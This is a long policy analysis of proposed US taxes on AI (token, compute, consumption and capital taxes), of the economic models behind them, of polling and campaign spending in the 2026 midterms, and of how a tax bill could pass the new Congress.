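Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz offer a more theoretical defense, arguing that a tax on technologies that replace workers can steer companies towards inventing tools that make workers more productive instead. This makes sense when the government finds it hard to compensate people afterwards for their losses. But steering requires a tax that distinguishes between the two kinds of technology, and a token tax doesn't. It would also apply to AI use in the occupations where Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found rising employment.

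Brynjolfsson suggested to the Journal that correcting the tax system's bias towards machines could be more effective than a new tax on computing. One way would be to cut the employer's payroll tax, which would help workers who compete with any machine, not just AI. But each percentage point of that tax brings in roughly $100 billion a year, about seven times what the 3% tax in the table would raise, and the government would have to find that money elsewhere.

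ITIF also doubts that automation is shrinking the tax base. Workers receive about 57% of national income, and ITIF calculates that this share would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year. But a one-year test can't detect a slow decline. If labor's share fell by one point a year for ten years, revenue might rise every year and still not keep up with the cost of pensions and health care, which tends to grow with the economy.

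A study by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, which Gordon and Patel summarize, partly supports ITIF's position. In every scenario they examined, AI improved the federal budget because faster growth gave the government more income to tax. Federal debt would otherwise rise from 101% of annual output today to 175% by 2056, and AI lowered the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest improvement came in the scenario where workers lost jobs and the gains went to the rich. The government may therefore have more money to help displaced workers than the campaigns assumed, although debt would still reach about 126% of output even in the best case.

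### Why Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the working paper behind their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how a government should raise money if machines come to do nearly all valuable work. In the first of their two stages, people earn little from labor but still own the machines and buy their output. Korinek and Lockwood assume competitive markets, constant tax rates, equal government payments to everyone, and that people can save and borrow freely.

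They begin with the tax on labor. The most it can raise, as a share of national output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their pay. With ε at 0.5, a labor tax could raise at most 46% of output if workers received 60% of income. If workers received 10%, it could raise at most 9.5%, however high the rate.

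The government could tax the income from capital instead, but that discourages saving. At 5% a year, $100 in savings grows to about $432 in 30 years. A 30% tax on each year's return cuts that to about $281 but doesn't change what the $100 would buy today. A 25% consumption tax reduces what the saver can buy by a fifth whether she spends the money now or in 30 years, so it gives her no reason to spend it sooner.

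A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth, because a billionaire pays it when he spends his fortune. In the model, a 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. The government then returns the money in equal payments, which makes the system progressive even though everyone pays the same rate.

By the same reasoning, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI used for consumption, such as a chatbot subscription for planning holidays. They would exempt the tokens that a pharmaceutical company buys, because taxing them would make medicine more expensive to produce. They would mostly keep a compute tax for a later stage, because it falls on productive equipment. Steyer wanted to tax corporate use and spare consumers, the reverse of their advice, and Casar's bill would tax both.

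Their recommendation makes an exception for rents, which are profits beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If a company would build a data center for a 10% return but its market dominance earns it 40%, the government can tax much of the difference without stopping the project. In practice, it's hard to tell which high profits are rents and which are rewards for risky bets that succeeded.

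The argument for a consumption tax also depends on rich people spending their money. An owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax while doing so, and keeps the power that comes with the fortune. Korinek and Lockwood address this problem in their second stage, when AI systems or a few owners absorb most of what the economy produces. Consumption taxes then don't reach most of that output, so the government has to tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate is about 4% of that capital a year, which leaves most of it to grow. Compute taxes become useful at this stage, but an economy with 4% unemployment is far from either stage.

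### Two models that disagree about AI profits

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about compute. In its model, production needs both physical equipment, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other. The model assumes that AI software can spread to any available hardware and that it eventually does every essential task better than people.

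Software then becomes abundant and hardware becomes scarce. Almost all income goes to the owners of chips and robots, and the shares going to human work and AI software shrink towards zero. Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on the software. It can reduce inequality at first, perhaps even more than a tax on capital, because few people own AI companies. In the long run they judge it the least effective of the policies they compare, because the income it taxes disappears. A tax on capital, including compute, keeps working if the government pays out the revenue equally. So does "universal basic capital", in which everyone receives a share of the income from capital and can't sell that share.

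The result against token taxes doesn't fully apply to the bills in Congress, because the price of AI in the model covers only software, while the price of a real token also covers the chips and electricity that produce it. If chips became scarce and $9 of every $10 that customers paid for tokens went to chip owners, a 3% token tax would still collect 30 cents on each $10.

Growiec and colleagues also leave out most of what worries Korinek and Lockwood. They examine how each policy would divide income, but deliberately don't specify how people would change their saving and investment in response. This omission makes a compute tax look better, because the tax might prevent some data centers from being built.

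*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) instead assumes that AI companies keep large profits. It simulates 2,000 households with different wages, savings and luck in investing. Competition drives down the profit on robots because anyone can build more of them, but the owner of the AI model charges a licence fee that competition never removes. The fee is worth about an eighth of the country's output, or a quarter or more in less cautious versions of the simulation.

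Which tax works best depends on where the owner lives. A country like Britain would pay the fee to a foreign company, so it needs to tax the fee before it leaves the country. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss the fee, but a tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the payment as it crosses the border, would reach it. In the United States the fee goes to American owners, so the problem is inequality at home. Wossnig finds that progressive taxes and wealth taxes are the right tools for that.

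Without a government, wealth inequality in the model settles at about 0.63 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone owns the same and 1 means that one household owns everything. An income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, but an annual wealth tax of 2% lowers it to about 0.15. Much of that larger drop occurs because the simulated government collects part of the wealth tax in shares, at a price that never falls however many it takes, and does so for 600 periods, or six centuries at the model's annual rates. Wossnig calls the size of the effect an upper bound. The finding that the wealth tax reduces inequality more than the income tax does is more believable than the specific numbers.

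Casar's charge on revenue resembles the levy that works in Wossnig's British case, so it would reach large AI profits if they appear. In their models, Growiec and colleagues expect income from AI software to dwindle, while Wossnig expects its owners to keep charging for it. Wossnig concedes that the large profits are still a forecast.

### Other ways to collect the money

Gordon and Patel argue for heavier taxes on capital income, using a scenario where workers lose jobs and the rich gain. In that scenario, taxing the gains at ordinary rates would bring federal debt below today's share of output. One of their options is to end step-up in basis. Under this rule, if a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion before he dies, his heirs can sell them without anyone paying income tax on the $999 million gain. Changing the rule would tax very large fortunes heavily without making AI more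 expensive for a hospital, but the government might wait decades for the money.

A higher corporate tax would bring in money sooner from companies that already make profits. Whether it discourages investment depends on how they deduct equipment. Suppose a company spends $100 on a server that brings in $105 a year later, just enough to be worthwhile. If it can deduct the $100 at once, a 21% tax saves it $21 now and takes about $22 of the $105 later. The company has put in $79 and received about $83, still a 5% return. In effect, the government pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds. If the server brings in $150 instead, the government takes 21% of that too.

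That is why the Tax Foundation wants to keep the immediate deduction and tax the profits that follow. ITEP instead wants deductions that would put AI on "a roughly neutral footing relative to labor", according to Leddy. Employers already deduct wages immediately, so slower deductions for servers would mainly be a rough offset to the payroll tax. They would also make the $105 server a losing investment, which suits someone who wants to slow automation but not someone who only wants revenue. A more precise correction would be to end the interest deduction on equipment that a company has already written off, because the two deductions together can subsidize the purchase.

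A broad consumption tax would raise far more than any AI tax. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a 37.5% rate could replace all the revenue that American governments now collect. People who have just lost their jobs would pay it too, but equal payments to all households can make up for that. If households spend $80,000 on average, a 10% tax could fund an $8,000 payment to each. A household that spends $40,000 would come out $4,000 ahead, and one that spends $400,000 would be $32,000 worse off. Without the payments, the tax would take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, because poor households usually spend most of what they earn.

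Public shareholding insures against uncertainty about AI. If AI stalls, the shares earn little but people keep their jobs, and if AI replaces workers, the shares should earn a lot. If the government buys the shares at the market price, that price already includes AI's expected success, and the purchase takes nothing from existing owners. Taking shares without paying for them, as Bernie Sanders proposed, does redistribute wealth, but investors would wonder whether the government might do it again. Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise tax on existing capital efficient in theory, but impractical because of this concern.

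### Which assumptions favor which tax

The choice depends largely on how many people lose work and on whether AI companies can keep their prices well above their costs.

| | AI companies compete and profits stay modest | A few AI companies keep very large profits |
|---|---|---|
| Few people lose work | Correct the payroll and interest advantages of machines | Tax corporate profits and capital gains more |
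| Many people lose work | Broad consumption tax with equal payments | Public shareholding and heavy taxes on excess profits |

If competition is strong, much of the gain from AI reaches customers as lower prices, leaving no enormous profits to tax. A government that needs money for millions of unemployed people would then have to tax spending in general. But if competition made software cheap and left chips scarce, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a tax on capital, including compute, would become more attractive. If a few companies dominate, taxing their excess profits could pay for much of the help without discouraging investment, and public shareholdings in those companies would give the public a claim on the profits.

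The evidence on jobs in late 2026 fits the top row better, but the gap among young workers is a reason not to rule out the bottom row. The right-hand column is harder to judge. A few providers supply most of the AI that American businesses buy, but the leading developers haven't turned that position into profits.

A token tax isn't the best choice in any of the four cases. Its main advantage is speed, as Casar emphasized, so it makes the most sense if layoffs come suddenly while AI companies are still losing money. A low rate would be enough at first, because a new tax takes time to set up and Congress could raise the rate later. Using the tax to slow the layoffs as well would require a much higher rate, which would do more of the harm to useful work that Restrepo warned about.

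## Did voters and campaign advertising take up the tax?

Most polls that asked about taxing AI companies in the summer of 2026 found majority support. Campaigns gave the idea much less attention. Candidates who attacked the technology industry in their ads talked mostly about electricity bills, political donations and tax breaks. The super PACs on both sides of the fight over AI regulation mostly avoided talking about AI.

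### Polls that asked about a tax

Four polls came fairly close to asking directly about the tax. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored its own survey and reported it in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, posted another in July. Working Families Power, the affiliate of the Working Families Party, commissioned a third, which was covered by The New Republic and by Common Dreams in *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, reported the fourth in a newsletter, *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*.

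| Poll | Whom it covered | Who or what the tax would fall on | Where the money would go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, 3–8 June | AI companies and data centers | A dividend for all Americans | 39.9% chose it from a list |
| Working Families Power | 2,511 working-class registered voters, June | Large companies that replace workers with AI | An unemployment fund | 69% in favor |
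| Data for Progress | Voters, July | AI companies | Job training; job creation; unemployment insurance; basic income | 74%; 74%; 70%; 59% in favor |
| Just Capital | Americans nationally | AI profits | Cash payments | First choice in almost every group |

None of these questions, as published, mentions tokens or computing power, or that companies might pass the tax on to their customers. People learned who would receive the money, and support would probably have been lower if they had also learned what the tax might cost them.

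Verasight's figure looks low because the company listed seven things that policymakers could do about AI and told people to check all the ones they would ask for. Someone who mildly favored a tax might have checked only the ideas she cared about most, but a yes-or-no poll would have counted her as a supporter. The tax and dividend still came first, but free retraining was close behind at 37.3%, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to be sure which was more popular. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

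In the Data for Progress poll, support for taxing AI companies was 15 percentage points higher when the tax would pay for job training than when it would pay for a basic income. That is encouraging for Greg Casar, who wants to spend the money on public jobs. But payments to everyone ranked first in the other two national polls. The name may explain part of the difference. Americans have argued about "universal basic income" at least since Andrew Yang's presidential campaign, while a "dividend" sounds more like something a shareholder is owed.

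Common Dreams points out that the tax was the least popular idea in the Working Families Power survey. Free training or education for displaced workers had 84% support. The survey wasn't meant to represent all voters. According to The New Republic, the pollsters defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings, and included extra people from swing districts.

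Just Capital's party breakdown is for a broader question, whether everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. Of those surveyed, 65% agreed, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. Republicans who want a share of that wealth don't necessarily want a new tax, but given these numbers, the near-silence of Republicans in Congress seems less likely to be a response to their own voters. Unlike older respondents, the youngest preferred sharing the wealth through public ownership, retraining and spending on AI safety rather than cash.

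In a much larger survey, the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, worked with the pollster Blue Rose Research to test 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. Each person read a very short case for and against a policy and then had to either support or oppose it. The center's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those in the other categories, including taxes.

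CSAIP also describes taxes and public ownership as among the least familiar ways of dealing with AI's economic effects, and people can change their minds quickly about ideas they have just heard of. A sentence of opposition in a survey also tests support much less than a month of television ads warning of a "national internet tax", as critics called Ron Wyden's plan.

Another Verasight poll gives a reason to be careful with all these numbers. It found that 69% of 1,690 adults would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, as Bernie Sanders has proposed, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Half the stock of the leading AI companies would be worth far more than years of revenue from a 3% tax on their sales, yet the idea polled as well as the tax did in the Working Families Power survey. Many people were probably saying that AI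 companies should give something back, rather than choosing between ways to do it.

### What the ads attacked

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, published *The AI Election* (2026), a study of election advertising, just before the vote. The group counted 136 races in which at least one side ran ads about what it calls "tech accountability": 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democratic campaigns ran them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28. By its count, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

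To find the ads, the group's staff searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance" and "kids online". They checked each match and saved one copy of each different ad. They also looked through Meta's and Google's political ad libraries. This method misses streaming television and some stations, so the true number of races may be higher. Each race counts once, whether a campaign ran a single cheap online ad or bought weeks of television, so the number of races doesn't measure how often voters saw the message.

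The estimate of $60 million in spending, or about $440,000 a race, is a better guide, though Tech Oversight attributes it only to "some estimates". For comparison, Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) found that House and Senate candidates raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent another $3.69 billion. Spending on ads about technology therefore came to less than 1% of the combined total, even before counting what candidates for governor raised.

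The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, said data centers were pushing up Alaskans' bills. James Talarico attacked his Republican opponent in Texas, Ken Paxton, over donations from the tech industry. Other candidates called for pauses in data center construction, warned about AI's dangers, or linked AI to denials of health coverage.

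The ads that mentioned tax were mostly about tax breaks. Tech Oversight described one ad as accusing Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska of supporting "tax giveaways" to Meta. Another ad linked Representative Eli Crane of Arizona to handouts for data centers. Several candidates had also pledged to end such breaks. David Crowley, who ran for governor of Wisconsin, came closer to demanding a new payment from tech companies. His ad promised to "make them pay" while the words "Big Tech" appeared on the screen. That could mean a tax, but it could equally mean higher electricity rates for data centers.

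Tech Oversight's summary of these themes doesn't mention new taxes on AI. But the listed search terms don't include "tax", "token" or even "AI", so the search might have missed an ad that promised to "tax AI to pay for jobs". The search also began on 1 July, after Tom Steyer and Alex Bores had lost their primaries and only weeks before Mallory McMorrow withdrew, so the three best-known token tax candidates hardly figure in it. The study is more informative about the general election, when campaigns in the closest races had settled on their main messages.

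A few outside groups wanted to make AI policy an election issue. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads against candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. The group also backed Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, who called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. El-Sayed had promised an automation levy, but the group's stated purpose was regulation, so its support for him doesn't show that it endorsed the levy.

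### The super PACs that avoided AI

Two rival networks spent most of the AI-related campaign money. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

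On election day Curi put their combined spending at more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, which was true but well short of the total. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, had already used federal filings to count $50.7 million in the primaries alone. After the election Stan reported $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a tracker run by Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed.

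In an update that included ads from mid-October, Citation Needed credited Leading the Future's network with $37.6 million in 243 expenditures. Its earlier figures, from July, show $9.3 million spent in support of Republicans and $7.2 million in support of Democrats. The network spent another $8 million on attacks, all against Democrats and almost all against Bores.

Curi found that the two networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI. This is a sensible approach for a super PAC, which needs the candidates it supports to win and remember who helped, or those it opposes to lose as a warning to others. Neither requires voters to agree with it about AI, so an ad about immigration or health care can work just as well, and probably better if voters dislike the industry paying for it. Sledge traces the approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of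 dollars in 2024.

The money is therefore better evidence of what AI companies and their critics wanted from Congress than of what voters wanted. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the industry's side mainly wanted to stop states from regulating AI and to punish lawmakers who tried. The investors behind Leading the Future would presumably have disliked a token tax as well, but H.R. 10044 had little chance of passing a Republican House, while states were already enacting rules on AI safety.

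The industry became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public Citizen opposes the super PACs, but Claypool's explanation is consistent with the amount of money they had not spent.

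The main exception was South Carolina. Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh quotes an ad that told voters data centers were paying for Graham's campaign "so they get no regulations". The quoted passage is about influence and regulation and doesn't mention tax.

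Even in the primaries, the $79 million in AI money was only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million, which is about 7% of that total. But the AI groups spent so much of their money on one Manhattan primary that it became one of the most closely watched contests of the year.

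### The fight over Bores, and the help for Foushee

Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against Bores, which is 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in the primaries and went to a single House race. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First supporting him. Both counts are close to the split that NOTUS reported after the vote. Bores lost even though his defenders spent almost twice as much as his attackers, so the attacks can't fully explain his defeat.

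Anthropic may have helped pay for his defense, but only indirectly. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. Such a restriction has limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff and research, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on election ads. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

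Amodei had also proposed a token tax, but the fight over Bores seems to have been about regulation. Bores's RAISE Act was the kind of state law that Leading the Future wanted to prevent. Axios was already describing him as a target of AI super PACs in February, and he didn't announce his AI dividend until April. Leading the Future therefore can't have picked him because of the tax, though it might have disliked him more afterwards.

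Public First had no obvious interest in the tax either, since Public First Action's candidate questionnaire apparently didn't cover taxation. If its ads for Bores followed the general pattern, they told voters little about AI policy and even less about a token tax. A leaflet or online ad may have mentioned his dividend, but there is no indication in accounts of the spending that either side made it a theme.

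Voters in the district also couldn't easily use the primary to express an opinion about AI because, according to Stan, Micah Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. The two men differed more clearly on the tax, which only Bores had proposed. The super PACs could have made the race a referendum on taxing AI if they had wanted to. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. It brought far less attention to his plan to share AI's wealth.

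Valerie Foushee of North Carolina received much less outside money, but she later co-sponsored Casar's bill. Rouhandeh reports that groups skeptical of AI spent more than $1 million to support her. He names only one other candidate above that level, the Texas Republican Carlos De La Cruz Jr. His count must leave out Bores, since Public First's $15 million for Bores is more than the $11 million he counts for all the candidates these groups supported.

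The dates make it unlikely that this money was connected to the token tax. Foushee represents a safely Democratic district where the March primary was the real contest, so groups that wanted to help her had most reason to spend before then. Casar didn't publish his idea until May or introduce the bill until August. The groups probably backed her because she was a Democrat friendly to AI safeguards. Her later support for the tax shows that a candidate helped by such groups could still want to tax the industry, which Anthropic's critics could not have assumed.

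### How much of the anger was about tax

Polls on AI in general show widespread worry that a tax campaign could draw on. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect the country's workers. A CNN poll in September found that more than 75% had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to Rouhandeh.

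Protecting workers could mean a token tax, free retraining or advance notice of layoffs, and the AP-NORC poll doesn't show which people had in mind. The poll also found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, so Democrats, who had proposed most of the taxes, had not yet gained much from doing so.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI's risks than over sharing its wealth. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap on Just Capital's question about sharing AI's wealth was about half as large. Gizmodo describes a poll in which people had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving American technology companies incentives to keep innovating. Nearly 60% chose the workers, including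 67% of Kamala Harris's voters and 50% of Donald Trump's. The question did not specify who would pay for the help.

People felt more strongly about data centers. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area. In a survey from mid-June to mid-July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% opposed a local data center, up 12 points in four months. But only 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, about the same as in the spring.

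The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* used a survey experiment to compare attitudes to data centers with attitudes to warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. It concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but treat a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry. If that were the full explanation, opposition to data centers should not have risen so quickly while views of AI stayed the same. Local complaints about power, water and noise must account for some of the increase.

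A federal tax wouldn't resolve those complaints. If Wyden's excise tax passed, a family living next to a data center would still have the building, the noise and perhaps the higher electricity bill, while the revenue went to displaced workers elsewhere. Andrea Salinas's bill would do a little more to address the complaints by spending revenue from an energy tax on public lands, housing and toxic cleanup, but it wouldn't stop the construction.

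The tax breaks were a better match for public anger. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), a March survey by a group that campaigns for clean energy, asked people to choose between two statements about data centers and local taxes. Only 16% agreed that data centers bring in massive revenue that helps pay for schools and roads, while 49% agreed that they often get large tax breaks and give the community too little in return. Among Harris voters, 54% chose the second statement, as did 44% of Trump voters. More than a third of respondents weren't sure. A voter who thinks data centers pay too little might accept a new tax, but ending the exemption is the more obvious remedy.

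Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found something similar. A message saying that technology companies should "pay their fair share instead of passing the costs onto consumers" had a net rating of +44. A message about trying to slow or stop data center construction had a net rating of only +4, even though it mentioned health, energy costs and billionaires. This may be somewhat encouraging for Wyden, who promises not to end data center development. But the costs that consumers notice are mostly on their electricity bills, and Josh Hawley's plan to make data centers supply their own power would also count as paying a fair share, without a tax.

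AI was also competing with bigger issues. In July, 28% of likely voters in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) named threats to democracy as their most important issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% health care. That leaves 16% for everything else, including AI. Some of those who named the economy were no doubt worried about losing work to AI, but a candidate could appeal to them without mentioning a tax on AI compute.

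In June Ravi Mangla, the spokesman for Working Families Power, complained to The New Republic that candidates were not taking "a political layup". By October well over a hundred campaigns were running ads against the technology industry, and most of them focused on electricity bills and corruption. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns spend heavily on a message only after careful polling and testing. If so, a new tax on AI probably either tested worse than complaints about electricity prices or was too unfamiliar for most campaigns to test.

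## What did the November results change?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will run the tax-writing committees from January 2027. Members of the party proposed almost all the AI taxes, but Democrats fell well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Donald Trump. The AI bills that Democrats described in the first days after the election did not include a tax.

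### The new Congress

Two days after the vote, Democrats had 253 House seats and 27 races were still open (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda*, 2026). By 4 December the count was 260 Democrats to 173 Republicans. No party had won so many seats since 1990 (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

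Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. The last result came from Alaska, where Mary Peltola beat the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, after running ads that blamed data centers for higher bills (Deccan Chronicle's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority*, 2026).

Most of the senators who had proposed AI taxes were not on the ballot. Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren, Brian Schatz, Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders have terms running until at least January 2029. Mark Warner, who wanted to deny data centers a tax deduction, was defending his seat in Virginia, which last elected a Republican senator in 2002.

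In the House, Greg Casar and the three other sponsors of his token tax come from strongly Democratic areas. Andrea Salinas, who proposed the energy tax, has a somewhat more competitive district in Oregon, but 2026 was a very good year for Democratic incumbents. None of them faced much threat in the general election, so their results are a poor measure of what their voters thought of taxing AI.

Their party's majority helps these sponsors' proposals more than the results of their own races do. Wyden is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, where he could schedule hearings on his data center tax. Casar will have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, but Democrats will chair both House committees that received the original.

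Among the newcomers, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan made the most far-reaching promises on AI, including the automation levy and a public stake of half the shares in the largest companies. His campaign also supported a higher tax rate on earnings above $1 million and a tax on wealth above $1 billion, according to *Now Elected, Democrats Want to Raise Taxes* (Geraghty, 2026), an opinion piece in the conservative magazine National Review. Those two proposals have many more supporters in Congress than the levy, so as a new senator he might well look for allies on them first.

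### What Democrats planned for 2027

Three days after the election, Reuters described the AI bills that Democrats planned to introduce, in a report that Claims Journal carried as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The bills would protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centers, require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, who will probably become Senate majority leader, said that energy costs would be among his priorities. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts planned bills on testing and liability.

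The choice of energy costs is unsurprising, since so many campaign ads were about electricity bills. Congress could address these costs without a tax, for instance by pressing state regulators to make data centers pay for the power lines built to serve them. Warren's tax on data center energy would raise money from the same companies, but it would lower household bills only if the government used the revenue to do so.

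The list is limited evidence about taxes, because Reuters was writing mainly about regulation and quoted neither Wyden nor Warren nor the Democrats who will lead the House tax committee. Wyden had published his draft bills only two weeks earlier, and nothing in the report suggests that he had abandoned them. The list does show that a tax was not among the first things Democrats mentioned when a reporter asked about AI.

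Even Casar, the token tax's main sponsor in the House, appears in the report for saying that AI executives should have to testify under oath, not for the tax. A majority can require this without the president's consent, because committees can compel testimony. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats had already asked five technology companies about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in unintended ways.

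Hearings could help an AI tax indirectly. Lawmakers could ask the companies how much revenue comes from American customers, how many tokens they process for their own products, and how much of that work runs abroad. Casar and Wyden would need such figures to estimate how much their taxes would raise, and neither has published an estimate.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.52% on 5 November, a day after shares had rallied on the election results. Reuters attributed the fall to worries that the new Congress would slow AI development and that the enormous spending on AI would not earn enough. Rosenberg and Rainey wrote that investors expected data center construction to slow. Neither account mentions a tax on AI.

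### How a tax bill could pass

A federal AI tax would go first to the Ways and Means Committee in the House and the Finance Committee in the Senate. The table shows the votes required if every member votes and all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
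| Pass the Senate under the special budget procedure | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

In the House, Democrats could lose 42 of their 260 votes and still pass a bill. Recent majorities were so narrow that small groups within a party could "wield a lot of influence", as the political scientist Michele Swers told Lee. A few objectors will now matter less. But a party that wins 260 seats has many members from districts that usually vote Republican, and Rosenberg and Rainey name "tax-averse moderates" as one obstacle to higher taxes. Casar's bill had four supporters in the old House, so it would need more than 200 others in the new one.

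Opponents in the Senate can filibuster most bills by prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending debate takes 60 votes. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", would be an obvious senator for Democrats to approach, but they would still need three more votes.

They could avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills that change taxes and spending. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. In it, they can instruct the tax committees to write a bill that raises a certain amount of revenue. The Senate can debate that bill for at most 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it.

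Under the Byrd rule, each provision in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and that effect can't be merely incidental to some other aim. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify, although it would have affected the budget.

The tax in Casar's bill would almost certainly qualify for budget reconciliation because it raises revenue. His grants for public jobs would probably qualify too. The conditions attached to those jobs are more doubtful, because a senator could challenge the rules on paid leave, or the requirement that a human perform the main duties, as labor policy with only an incidental effect on the budget. Wyden's excise tax would raise few such problems.

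Mandatory testing of AI models would raise more procedural objections in the Senate than an AI tax, because testing has little to do with revenue or spending. The tax therefore has an easier route through the Senate than some of the regulation that Democrats rank above it, but it would lose that advantage once the bill reached the president.

The president can still veto a bill passed through reconciliation. Republicans used the process for their 2025 tax cuts, and Democrats used it in 2022 for a law that included a minimum tax on large corporations, but in both cases the president wanted to sign. Trump hasn't said he would veto an AI tax, but he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, and three days after the election he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing the technology. He seems unlikely to sign a tax on the industry.

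Democrats might instead add an AI provision to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as a government funding bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested this for AI regulation and told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Trump would then have to accept the provision or risk a shutdown. A testing requirement might survive the bargaining, particularly after a serious AI accident. Republicans would find a tax harder to accept, since most of those in Congress have signed a pledge against raising income taxes and would be wary of any new tax.

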